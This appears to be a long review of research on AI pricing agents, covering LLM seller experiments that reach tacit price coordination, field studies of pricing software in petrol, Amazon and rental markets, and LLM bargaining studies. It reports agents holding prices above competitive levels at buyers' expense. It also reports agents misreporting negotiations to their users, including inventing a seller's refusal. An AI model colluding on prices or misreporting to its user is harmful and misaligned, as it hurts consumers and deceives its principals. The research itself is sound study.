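The table gives averages over the last 50 rounds. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those rounds. For comparison, buyers' surplus is 1.02 at the competitive price and 0.36 at the monopoly price.

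| Sellers | Average price | Collusion index | Buyers' surplus | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 14 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 1 |
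| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 16 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 0.92 | 3 |
| 2 DeepSeek, 2 GPT | 1.55 | −0.11 | 0.96 | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 5 |

Claude sellers on their own captured 79% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, usually settling on a single price within 10 to 15 rounds. Gemini sellers captured 72%, and would have captured more if prices in four of their runs had not stuck at 3.00. DeepSeek sellers undercut each other a cent at a time. This brought them close to the competitive price in half of their runs, and in the rest they stopped at a higher price.

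GPT sellers earned less than they would have under competition, and their customers were worse off than under a monopoly. In 14 of the 20 runs, prices drifted up to between 2.8 and 3.2, far above the monopoly level, and in two runs they fell below cost. The agents' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near the other sellers' prices, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last. The outcome was empty because prices depended on neither costs nor demand.

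Fish and colleagues showed that worrying about price wars raises one model's prices, but this worry does not seem to explain the differences between models in Lee's experiment. DeepSeek sellers mentioned a price war in their notes in 53% of rounds, Gemini sellers in 26%, and Claude and GPT sellers in about 4%. If fear of price wars were the main reason for high prices, DeepSeek sellers should have charged the most and Claude sellers much less. Claude and Gemini sellers wrote mostly about stability and holding their price.

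### Who leads and who profits

Mixing models made little difference on average. The collusion index was 0.31 across all mixed markets and 0.40 across single-model ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The index depended much more on which models were mixed.

Lee traces this to the first 30 rounds. Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 in all 220 cases, and Claude sellers opened at 2.50 in all 220 of theirs. DeepSeek sellers opened at 2.74 on average and GPT sellers at 1.87, with a lot of variation. In most markets prices then fell, because sellers often cut their own price after a rival undercut them. Gemini and Claude sellers did this about half the time, and DeepSeek sellers 63% of the time.

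After round 30, Gemini and Claude cut their prices in response to a new undercut only about one time in five, so prices in markets without GPT tended to stay where they were by then. Gemini's prices started highest and stopped falling at the highest level, so markets with Gemini generally settled at a high price. This held even when Gemini competed with a different model, as long as that model also stopped cutting prices. Opening prices only partly explain where prices settled, since DeepSeek sellers opened higher than Claude sellers but ended up lower.

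This also suggests that threats did not keep prices high. A seller that undercut the others in a settled market would usually have gone unpunished. Prices seem to have stayed high largely because no seller tried hard enough to lower them, as with many of the Q-learning programs.

The market with one seller of each model ended up close to competitive, with an index of 0.02, and this result was nearly the same in both batches of ten runs. But it is hard to say whether the cause was variety or the presence of GPT, which tended to keep prices moving. Only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without it. A market with only Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek would have separated the two explanations, but Lee did not run one. The results for individual pairs are less certain. None is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and the index for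 Gemini with GPT was 0.05 in the first batch and 0.65 in the second.

In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini kept prices high, but DeepSeek profited more from them. Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. At exactly those prices, each Gemini seller would serve 20% of potential customers and earn 0.167 per round, while each DeepSeek seller would serve 25% and earn 0.197 because its price is 0.06 lower. Both profits are well above the competitive profit of 0.08.

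Economists call this *price leadership*. One firm holds a high price, and the others profit by charging slightly less. Lee draws on a 1983 model by d'Aspremont and colleagues, in which the leaders keep the price up by restricting their sales and the followers earn more because they don't restrict theirs. Nobody assigned the agents these roles, which came from each model's tendencies.

In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. In the market with one of each, Claude finished slightly ahead of DeepSeek. Fish and colleagues also found unequal earnings between two GPT-4 agents with different instructions. The agent with the warning about profitability charged more, but the agent with the reminder about undercutting earned more.

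DeepSeek sellers had an index of 0.87 when they competed with Gemini, but 0.24 when they competed with each other. Each firm would therefore prefer to use the follower while its rivals use the leader, but if every firm chooses the follower, none of them has a leader to follow. Lee did not test markets where three sellers use one model and the fourth uses another, so the results don't show what a single firm gains by switching.

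### What the cheapest models can and cannot show

Lee's ranking covers four small models that did almost no reasoning, tested with one set of instructions in one market, so it does not show that Claude models in general coordinate more than GPT models. A stronger model might notice that it would earn far more by moving its price away from 3.00, or it might find the monopoly price more reliably. These two improvements would push prices in opposite directions.

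More reasoning does not necessarily bring prices down. GPT-5.2 charged well above the competitive price even when it reasoned at length. Bichler and colleagues varied how much another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, reasoned in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. One seller saw the full price history and the other saw a summary. Without reasoning, both sellers stayed at the highest price customers would pay and shared the profit equally. With a medium amount of reasoning, prices were still close to that level, but the seller with the full history took 96% of the profit. These were single runs, so they don't establish how reasoning usually affects prices.

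### Unequal patience and unequal information

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion than Lee. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, they argue that coordination between language models weakens once sellers differ in realistic ways. In their main experiments, they varied the sellers' goals and information but ran every seller on the same model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that reasons before it answers.

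The instructions set each agent's patience with a discount factor, which was 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for short-sighted ones. A short-sighted agent therefore counted only profit in the current round, so the threat of a later price war could not deter it.

Information matters because a seller can only punish a price cut that it notices. Suppose a cut gains *g* today, a price war costs *L* in every later round, and the rival notices the cut with probability ρ. The high price then holds if

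δ ≥ *g* / (*g* + ρ*L*)

When both sellers in the two-seller market charge the monopoly price, *g* is about 0.074 and *L* is about 0.115. If the rival always notices, the threshold is 0.39, as before. If it notices half the time, the threshold rises to 0.56, and if it never notices, no seller is patient enough. In the experiment, one agent could see its rival's past prices and the other could see only its own results.

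Each combination ran ten times. A run ended once the two prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. Keppo and colleagues also ran a smaller check with GPT-5-mini, with five runs per combination. They report prices, and the table adds the collusion index that would result if both sellers charged the average price.

| Two sellers | DeepSeek price | Index | GPT-5-mini price | Index |
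|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 0.91 | 2.31 | 0.14 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 0.49 | 2.00 | 0.96 |
| Only one sees its rival's prices | 1.58 | 0.36 | 2.09 | 0.83 |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 0.00 | 1.05 | −1.75 |

The DeepSeek results fit the theory well. Two patient agents came close to the monopoly profit, two short-sighted ones charged the competitive price, and unequal pairs ended up in between. In one run with unequal information, the agent that could not see its rival's prices kept its price at 1.60 throughout. The other agent raised its price, got no response, and settled at 1.55 to take some of its rival's customers.

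"Fragile" is still a strong word for this, because the unequal pairs kept between a third and a half of the extra profit. The formula also does not predict such a large effect of information. With a discount factor of 0.95, a rival that noticed only one price cut in twenty would deter cheating, and a seller that cannot see its rival's price can still see its own sales fall.

The GPT-5-mini results are harder to reconcile with the paper's conclusion. Prices fell when the sellers became unequal, which Keppo and colleagues take as support. But the two patient agents had priced so far above the monopoly level that they earned little more than competitive sellers. The fall brought prices closer to that level, which made the sellers much more profitable while customers still paid more than a monopolist would have charged.

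The short-sighted GPT-5-mini agents also did not follow their instructions. They priced almost at cost and earned about a tenth of the competitive profit. They seem to have taken the instructions as a cue to undercut instead of working out the best price for a single round.

### More sellers and other algorithms

Keppo and colleagues also report that coordination broke down as the number of DeepSeek sellers grew. Three patient sellers charged 2.00, four charged 1.63, and five charged 1.51, though the five sellers' prices never settled. The competitive price also falls as sellers are added, from 1.47 with two to 1.33 with four and about 1.31 with five, so four sellers charged 23% above the competitive price and five charged about 15% above it. More sellers did lower prices, but not as close to the competitive level as the paper suggests. It compares every market with the two-seller price of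 1.47, which puts the five-seller price only 3% above competitive.

A Q-learning rival was more disruptive. Keppo and colleagues trained Q-learning programs against each other, then matched each with a language model for up to 1,000 rounds, and prices never settled. The lower of the two final prices was about 2% above the competitive price if the Q-learner had stopped learning, and 8% above if it was still learning. The language model kept trying to hold a steady price, while the Q-learner's price kept jumping around. The matches were too short to show what would happen over the hundreds of thousands of rounds that Q-learners usually need.

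### Why the experiments disagree

Lee's sellers ran different models, but they all had the same goal and saw everyone's prices. Keppo and colleagues mostly kept the model the same and varied the sellers' goals and information. Both results can be true, because sellers may coordinate with a seller that runs a different model and still fail to coordinate with one that has a different goal or cannot see their prices.

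The one case where the designs overlap supports this. When Keppo and colleagues matched their 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one, both patient and with the same information, the average price was 1.78, almost as high as with two identical models, but it took more than twice as long to settle. In the run they describe in detail, the larger model held a steady price early on and the smaller one gradually followed. The larger model then charged slightly less than the smaller one, so the leader is not always the one that loses out.

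Bichler and colleagues' experiments suggest that the information sellers see affects prices more than the way they choose those prices. In the starting version, two Gemini 3 Flash sellers saw the full price history and charged about the monopoly price. Having them choose from a list of prices, or give probabilities for several prices, made almost no difference. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the history with a summary of how each price had performed, roughly halved the gap between their prices and the competitive level. Doing both lowered prices further. When the sellers also set probabilities that stayed in force for 50 rounds, only 13% of the gap was left. Results varied a lot across the five runs of each version, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

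Nearly all of the agents' notes also discussed the rival when agents had full histories and visible prices, but only 3% to 6% did when they had summaries and hidden prices. Most notes in that second condition were about which prices had sold well. An agent that never considers its rival's reaction has little reason to avoid a profitable price cut.

Lee's agents all saw every price, so the experiment did not vary price visibility, which is probably the condition that matters most for coordination. Other differences also make the numbers hard to compare. Lee used four sellers, while Keppo and colleagues usually used two. Lee's agents saw 20 rounds of history and hardly reasoned, while the DeepSeek agents saw up to 100 rounds and reasoned at length. Keppo and colleagues stopped a run once prices had stayed close together for 100 rounds, but Lee avoided early stopping because a pilot had shown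 that some markets change late.

Prices can still stay well above cost when one seller can't see its rival's prices. In another of Bichler and colleagues' single runs, the cheapest seller got every customer. Cost was 0.10, and customers would pay up to 0.36. One agent saw the full history, while the other saw only a summary of its own results, without its rival's prices. The agent with the full history repeatedly returned to a high price. The other inferred from its own sales that high prices were still profitable and followed its rival up, usually staying just below it. It took 71% of the profit over the last 100 rounds. Customers paid about 0.26 on average.

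## Has pricing software raised prices in real markets?

Field studies link pricing software to higher prices at German petrol stations, in American rental housing and among some Amazon sellers. The causes seem to differ, and on Amazon the software at first lowered prices.

Real markets are harder to study than simulations. Firms rarely say that they use pricing software, and vendors keep their algorithms secret. Firms also choose whether to adopt it, so adopters may differ from other firms in ways that affect prices with or without the software. Software can also raise prices without weakening competition, because better demand forecasts may show a firm that it was charging too little.

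### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public authority within a minute. The 2021 version covers about 16,000 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. The average station charged €1.36 a litre and kept a margin of 8.3 cents after tax and the wholesale price.

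No public record shows which stations use pricing software, so Assad and colleagues looked for sudden changes in behaviour. They measured how often each station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it reacted to a nearby rival. For each measure, they found the week when the station's behaviour shifted most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these shifts fell within four weeks of each other.

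This method identified 3,323 adopters. More than half changed their behaviour in the spring or summer of 2017, around the time trade publications reported that the software had become widely available. Stations with a break in the number of price changes went from six changes a day to nine, and those with a break in reaction time cut it from 64 minutes to 54.

Stations that adopted the software might have been better managed, or might have adopted it because local conditions were changing. The researchers therefore estimated the effect from the part of adoption that a station's brand could predict, since a brand's national decision should have little to do with conditions on one street. For each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of a brand's other stations that had adopted, a station's own chance of having adopted rose by about 6.5 points.

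Adoption raised margins by 0.8 cents on average, or about 9%. In postcodes with exactly two stations, the average margin rose by 3.2 cents, or 38%, when both adopted, but did not change significantly when only one did.

The increase took time to appear. The table shows the estimated change in the average margin, in cents per litre, compared with two-station markets where neither station had adopted the software.

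| Time since adoption | One station adopted | Both stations adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 7 to 12 months | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| More than a year | −0.1 | 3.9 |

Only the 3.9 is significant at the usual 5% level.

The stations also reacted differently to each other once both had adopted the software. The chance that one responded to the other's price cut with its own within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, but they became no more likely to follow a price increase. In markets without adopters, the usually more expensive station undercut the other on about 10% of days. This almost stopped once both had adopted. Assad and colleagues conclude that the programs had learned that undercutting is unprofitable because the rival always follows.

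The delay supports this explanation. A fixed rule to match every price cut would also discourage undercutting, but it should have worked sooner. It also wouldn't explain why the stations' tendency to match cuts kept growing after the first year. Software that had failed to learn to compete would have produced high margins at first and lower ones later.

However, the programs can't have learned the way the Q-learning programs in the simulations did. Nine price changes a day is about 3,300 a year, and Calvano and colleagues' programs typically needed 850,000 rounds. Only one vendor, the Danish company a2i Systems, has published details of its method. It describes a neural network that predicts results from past data, and doesn't mention deliberately experimenting with prices. The German stations may have used something else, or vendors may have trained their software in advance.

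### How solid is the petrol result?

The weakest point is that nobody has confirmed that the stations counted as adopters actually used pricing software. A German trade magazine reported that a2i's software had been available in Germany since the summer of 2017, but a2i told the researchers that it had never been active there. A station might also look like an adopter only because it was reacting to a rival that had adopted. This was probably not common, since in 390 of the nearly 1,300 two-station markets only one station ever counted as an adopter. The results also held when the researchers used only measures that did not involve a rival.

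If a brand changed its whole pricing policy in 2017, with or without new software, that could also explain both the breaks in behaviour and the higher margins. But such a policy should have raised margins even in markets where only one station changed its behaviour, and margins did not rise there.

To check whether better forecasting was responsible, the researchers looked at stations with no competitor in their postcode, where forecasting should still raise margins but weaker competition can't. Margins at these stations rose by a statistically insignificant 0.3 cents, compared with 0.9 cents for adopters with competitors. However, the 0.3-cent estimate is so uncertain that the true increase could also have been 0.9 cents. The difference between one adopter and two is better evidence against the forecasting explanation, since a station's forecasts should improve whether or not its neighbour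 buys the software.

That difference depends on about a hundred markets where both stations adopted, so its size is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 38% increase runs from about 10% to 66%. Estimates have also changed between versions. Assad's 2020 working paper gave 28%. Clark and Ershov (2023) summarise the final version in a short article also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. That version used four signs of adoption, including reactions to oil prices and the weather, and found an average increase of about 15% for adopters and almost 40% in markets with two or three stations when all of them adopted.

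The study also can't show whether neighbouring stations used the same vendor. Two separate programs that learned to keep prices up would be coordinating tacitly, but a single vendor's program might have been setting both stations' prices with data from each.

### Fast and slow online retailers

Prices can also rise because one seller reacts faster than another. Brown and MacKay studied this in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), using hourly prices from five major online retailers. Their data include seven brands of allergy medicine, such as Claritin and Zyrtec. Each retailer changed its prices at regular intervals, some much more often than others. The faster ones appeared to use automatic rules based on their rivals' prices.

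In the earlier example of two sellers without costs, each sells 2.5 − (its own price) + 0.4 × (its rival's price), and both charge 1.56 if they choose prices at the same time. Suppose instead that one seller can change its price only once a week, while the other responds within the hour.

1. The fast seller's best reply to any price *p* is 1.25 + 0.2*p*.
2. The slow seller knows this, so it expects that raising its own price will also raise its rival's. It loses fewer customers from an increase than it would if the rival's price stayed put.
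3. Its best price is therefore 1.63, and the fast seller replies with 1.58.

Both sellers earn more than before, and the fast one gains more. The increase is small here because few customers switch between the sellers. With 0.8 instead of 0.4, the competitive price is 2.08, the slow seller charges 2.57, and the fast one charges 2.28.

Neither seller threatens the other or gives up profit it could have made. In Brown and MacKay's more general model, all firms can charge higher prices when one of them adopts better technology. If every firm uses fast algorithms, prices can even reach the collusive level without the usual punishments.

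Sellers can buy this difference in speed. In a letter to the UK competition authority, MacKay and Brown point out that one vendor charges $249 a month to respond to competitors within 90 seconds and $79 for hourly changes. Two rivals could therefore use the same vendor's software and still react at different speeds.

Brown and MacKay's data show that retailers change prices at different speeds and seem to follow each other's prices. Brown and MacKay use a model to conclude that this raises prices, which is less direct evidence than comparing prices before and after retailers adopted pricing software. The researchers also infer the pricing rules from price movements, without seeing the software.

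German petrol stations did not show the same effect. If unequal speed had raised prices there, margins should have increased when only one of two stations adopted pricing software. Assad and colleagues found no significant change in margins at stations whose rival had adopted it. But German adopters did not become much faster, so this result does not rule out the effect among online retailers, whose speeds differ much more.

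### Amazon sellers who raise prices on purpose

Many Amazon sellers use *repricers*, programs that change prices according to rules the seller picks from a menu. A seller usually decides how far to undercut its cheapest competitor and sets a minimum price. Some repricers also offer a *resetting* strategy, which returns the price to a high level once undercutting brings it down to the minimum.

Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* examines these strategies with data from a repricing company. Sellers who started using a repricer lowered their prices by 16.9% on average, and prices in their markets fell by 9.7%. Most of the sellers had chosen to undercut competitors, which a program does faster and more persistently than a person.

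Resetting had the opposite effect. Suppose two sellers offer the same pair of shoes, and their programs have undercut each other from $30 down to $20. One program then resets its price to $30. The other only has to stay just below that, so its price rises to $29.90 and the undercutting starts again. Customers now pay about $25 on average, whereas without the reset the price would have stayed near $20.

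In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, adopting a resetting strategy eventually raised both competitors' prices and market prices by 11.4%. If this increase followed the earlier 9.7% fall, the market price would end up within 1% of where it began. This comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different sets of products.

These cycles resemble the ones that Klein's Q-learning programs learned, but here people designed the rule so that competitors would follow a price increase, and sellers chose it from a menu. This makes Amazon the clearest case of a simple rule raising prices. Better forecasting is unlikely to explain the increase, because these rules respond to competitors' prices and don't forecast demand.

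Musolff found that cycling was still relatively rare, even among products where at least one seller used a repricer. His model suggests that it could become much more common if the available strategies stay the same, and that the average price over a cycle would then be the monopoly price. This is a prediction about sellers' future choices, and Amazon or the repricing companies could change the rules first.

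### Rents, and the problem of better forecasting

Many competing landlords take pricing advice from the same program. The main US supplier is RealPage, which recommends rents to apartment management companies and has faced lawsuits over this practice. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) studied rents and occupancy in the 50 largest metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019.

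They collected data on software adoption by hand from industry surveys, press releases and the social media profiles of management companies, rather than inferring it from rents. By the end of 2019, about a quarter of the buildings in their data used pricing software. Nearly all of that software was either RealPage's YieldStar or LRO, a rival product that RealPage bought in December 2017.

Calder-Wang and Kim wanted to distinguish coordination from *responsive pricing*, in which software helps each landlord adjust to the market more quickly. Both should raise rents in a boom. In a recession, responsive pricing should lower rents and fill more flats, whereas coordination should keep rents up and leave more flats empty. The table compares these predictions with the researchers' findings.

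| Comparison | Responsive pricing | Coordination | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters and others, recession | Lower rents, fewer empty flats | Higher rents, more empty flats | Lower rents, fewer empty flats |
| Adopters and others, recovery | Higher rents, more empty flats | Higher rents, more empty flats | Higher rents, more empty flats |
| Adopters with more neighbours on the same software | Rents and occupancy move together | Higher rents, more empty flats | Higher rents, more empty flats |

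The recession shows that the software made rents more responsive, and some tenants benefited. But responsive pricing alone can't explain the last row, where adopters charged more and had more empty flats when more of their neighbours used the same product. Neighbours using the other product made no significant difference.

Rising costs could also produce that pattern if they were highest where the software was most common. The researchers therefore estimated how tenants in ten cities choose between buildings, then worked out which kind of behaviour fitted the rents better.

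Suppose a flat rents for $1,500 a month, and the estimates imply that a landlord acting alone would add a markup of $300. A landlord that also counted the profits of other buildings on the same software would add $325, because some of the tenants it loses would move to those buildings. The implied monthly cost of providing the flat is therefore $1,200 in the first case and $1,175 in the second. Researchers can't observe the true cost, but they can repeat the calculation for thousands of flats. If they have assumed the right landlord behavior, the implied costs should not vary with conditions that affect only the markup.

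Before RealPage bought LRO, this test favoured joint profit maximisation among users of each product but found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different products. The result for the merged company was not significant, which the researchers attribute to the two systems remaining separate.

The estimated difference in markup was $25 a month per flat in 2019. Across the 4.2 million flats that used the software, this is about $1.3 billion a year, although the paper gives about $1.5 billion.

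The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also tries to isolate the effect of coordination, and its estimate is higher. It puts the cost at $70 a month per flat and $3.8 billion in 2023, according to *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*, a summary by the housing advocacy group NLIHC.

The Council of Economic Advisers' estimate is not independent confirmation, because it uses an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's demand estimates (*Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing*, 2024). In those estimates, a building that raises its rent by 1% loses 4.79% of its demand, but if all buildings do so, demand falls by only 1.93%. The Council picks a figure between the two according to how many flats use the software. If a quarter do, the figure is about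 4.1, and the standard markup formula then raises a $1,500 rent by about $73. The calculation assumes that coordination exists and estimates what it would cost. It also assumes that tenants do not become more sensitive as rents rise, which may make the estimate too high.

In a PYMNTS article, Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol suggest why the smaller estimate is so small. They point out that a nearly full building has little room for tenants who leave a more expensive one, so landlords have less to gain from coordinating. They also note that a landlord acting alone may leave a flat empty in the hope of renting it for more later. Empty flats alone are therefore weak evidence of coordination, though this motive doesn't explain why vacancies increase when neighbours use the same software.

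Calder-Wang and Kim find that markups look as if adopters were maximising joint profit, but they have not seen the algorithms and can't say how this happens. The software may recommend rents that are good for its clients as a group, or it may pool their data so that each landlord responds in its own interest to the same information. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues try to separate these explanations in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary draft from January 2026, since shared information can change prices even when nobody colludes.

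Assad and colleagues cite Miklós-Thal and Tucker (2019), who found that better demand prediction can make collusion possible in some markets and undermine it in others. It can undermine collusion because a seller with good forecasts knows when undercutting would be most profitable. Evidence that software improves forecasts therefore does not show that it leaves competition unchanged.

### Language models in the field

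All of these studies concern conventional pricing software. In an October 2026 literature review, Lee calls the field evidence that algorithms raise prices "substantial", while Wu and Zeevi call the evidence on collusion "sparse" in the same month. Both papers rely on the German petrol study and Musolff's work on Amazon. The language-model studies in Lee's review are all experiments, so the review offers no field evidence on whether firms that use these models charge more.

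Researchers looking for such evidence may need different methods from the ones that worked in Germany. Margins there took about a year to rise, which helped researchers distinguish learning from a fixed rule. In laboratory experiments, language models often reached high prices within a few dozen rounds, so there may be no such delay. A firm could also switch to a new model or reword its instructions without changing how often it adjusts prices, so a search for sudden changes in pricing behaviour could miss either change.

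## Who gains when two agents bargain with each other?

When two language-model agents can both gain from a trade, they usually reach a deal. Which side gets the better price depends on the models involved, and often on the first price mentioned.

### What theory predicts

Suppose a seller would accept as little as 40 for an item and a buyer would pay up to 80. A trade gives them 40 to divide, which economists call the *surplus*. At a price of 50, the buyer gains 30 and the seller gains 10. Any price between 40 and 80 is better for both than no deal, so whether they trade and how they split the surplus are separate questions.

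In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the price that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Here that product is (price − 40) × (80 − price), which is largest at a price of 60. This is the *Nash bargaining solution*, which is different from the Nash equilibrium. It depends on what each side could do without a deal. If the buyer could get the same item elsewhere for 70, it would pay at most 70 here, and the price would fall to 55.

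In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled the haggling itself. The two sides take turns making offers, and every round of delay makes a deal worth less to them. Let *b* be the buyer's discount factor and *s* the seller's. Each side offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless. If *x* is the buyer's gain when the buyer makes the offer, and *y* is the seller's gain when the seller makes it, then

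40 − x = s × y and 40 − y = b × x

which gives

x = 40 × (1 − s) / (1 − b × s)

If both discount factors are 0.9, a buyer that makes the first offer gains 21 of the 40. If the seller is less patient, with a discount factor of 0.8, the buyer gains 28.6 and the price falls from about 59 to about 51. Patience affects the split much more than going first does. The two sides agree immediately because each can work out what the other would accept.

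Both results assume that each side knows the other's limit. Suppose instead that the seller thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to be 80 or 50, and can make one final offer. Asking 80 succeeds half the time and earns 20 on average, while asking 50 always succeeds but earns only 10. The seller therefore asks 80, and if the buyer's limit is 50, they miss a trade that would have created a surplus of 10.

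Letting the buyer make the offer would solve the problem here, but not if the seller's limit were private too. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when both limits are private and either side might have nothing to gain, some worthwhile trades will fail under any bargaining procedure that is voluntary and has no outside subsidy. A failed negotiation is therefore not always an agent's mistake.

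### Project Deal

The folding bike that sold for $65 was one of more than 500 items on offer in Project Deal. Claude interviewed each of the 69 employees for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic gave each employee $100 to spend, and the agents then traded on the company's Slack.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

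The same items sold for different prices depending on the model. Opus sellers got $2.68 more per item than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are noticeable against the median price of $12, but the mean of $20.05 is a fairer comparison for an average difference, and each is 12% or 13% of it. When a Haiku agent sold the folding bike to the same buyer, it got $38. Opus users also completed about two more deals each.

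Participants barely noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. Participants could compare their results from all four markets, whereas a real customer would see only one and be even less likely to notice.

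Asking an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had set higher asking prices in their interviews. After adjusting for that, the difference was about $1. Aggressive buyers paid slightly more than others, if anything. People chose their own instructions, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison between models, which Anthropic assigned at random.

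The sample also limits what the experiment can show. The participants were volunteers from one AI company, trading with colleagues and spending the company's money. Both models came from the same company. The price differences come from the mixed markets, where nobody carried out the deals. Opus agents may have been better at finding good trading partners, which would make their bargaining advantage look larger than it was.

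Users may gain more by taking part in the negotiation than by giving their agent instructions beforehand. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight recent models and had another language model play the user. Agents that could consult this user earned 13.7% more on average than agents with only a written description of the user's wishes. A conversation at the start accounted for about half of the gain, and a user who replied only "I'll leave it to you" produced no gain. But agents misreported the negotiation to their users in 13% of runs. One told its user that the seller would not lower the price, although the seller had never said so.

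### What a weaker agent costs

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of models, from GPT-3.5 to o3, in bargaining over electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget.

Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 bargaining against itself as the baseline. When GPT-3.5 replaced it as the buyer, the average price rose by 2.1%. When GPT-3.5 replaced it as the seller, the price fell by 14.1%. The researchers describe this drop as the seller earning 14.1% less, but the seller's costs stayed the same, so its profit must have fallen by a larger percentage.

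Some weak agents also broke their principals' rules. Qwen2.5-7B went over its budget in nearly 12% of cases and sold below cost in nearly 8%, while the newer GPT and DeepSeek models went over budget in fewer than 3%. Agents overspent only when the budget was below the retail price, and sometimes the right decision was to walk away. Other weak buyers kept haggling after the seller's final offer until they reached the 30-round limit.

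Buyers that could spend more than the retail price got discounts almost nine percentage points smaller than those of buyers with the tightest budgets. Some revealed their budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the retail price. They treated the budget as a price to aim for, although their instructions were to pay as little as possible.

### A negotiation with a known solution

Agents are easier to judge when theory gives a precise answer to compare them with. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, built such a test around a supply contract. A buyer and a seller negotiate the quantity and total payment for goods that cost 30 each to make and sell for 60 in shops. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low, so a buyer with high demand might pretend it is low to get better terms.

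Liang and Xu compared nine models with a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each side acts in its own best interest given its beliefs about the other and revises those beliefs sensibly after each offer. The agents knew both discount factors but not the equilibrium strategy.

In the main experiment, where each model bargained with a copy of itself, the agents agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95% of the possible surplus before discounting for delay. But they took three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. After discounting, they kept 66% of the surplus, compared with 96% in equilibrium. A firm might lose much less in practice, because the experiment's discount factors sharply reduced the surplus with each extra round, while real agents exchange offers in seconds.

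The most capable models never accepted a loss-making contract in these matches, but 36% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and 20% of Qwen2.5-14B's ended in one. These two models were the oldest and the only ones that did not reason before answering, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Buyers made most of these mistakes, probably because they had to estimate uncertain sales, while sellers only had to check that the payment covered their costs.

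Patience moved the split in the direction Rubinstein's theory predicts, but not as far. When the buyer's discount factor was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, the theory predicted that the buyer would get about 13% of the surplus, but it got 40%. With the two values swapped, the prediction was 91% and the buyer got 71%. Liang and Xu call patience the strongest driver of the split because it accounts for 90% of the variation their analysis explains. But that analysis explains only 15% of the total variation and leaves out which company made the model.

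That omission matters, as the buyer's share shows:

| Company | Most capable model | Middle model | Least capable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 38% | 42% | 40% |
| Google | 54% | 51% | 44% |
| Alibaba | 91% | 67% | 53% |

When the top models bargained with each other, Gemini 3 Pro took 67% of the surplus as buyer and 48% as seller. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as seller. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one did better in both roles. A GPT-5.2 seller gave up 35% of the surplus to a GPT-5-mini buyer, while a GPT-5-mini seller gave up 52% to a GPT-5.2 buyer.

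A firm can also choose how patient its agent claims to be. When a seller's true discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more if the instructions gave it as 0.9. However, the buyer's instructions presented this figure as a fact. In a real market, buyers would have no reason to believe a seller's claim of great patience, because every seller would have an incentive to make one.

### The first price

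A seller's opening offer can carry information about its costs, since a seller with high costs has to ask for more. But agents often open with a round number. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) gave sellers costs between 20 and 40 and buyers limits between 60 and 80. The sellers' opening prices clustered at multiples of five, especially 50, regardless of their costs.

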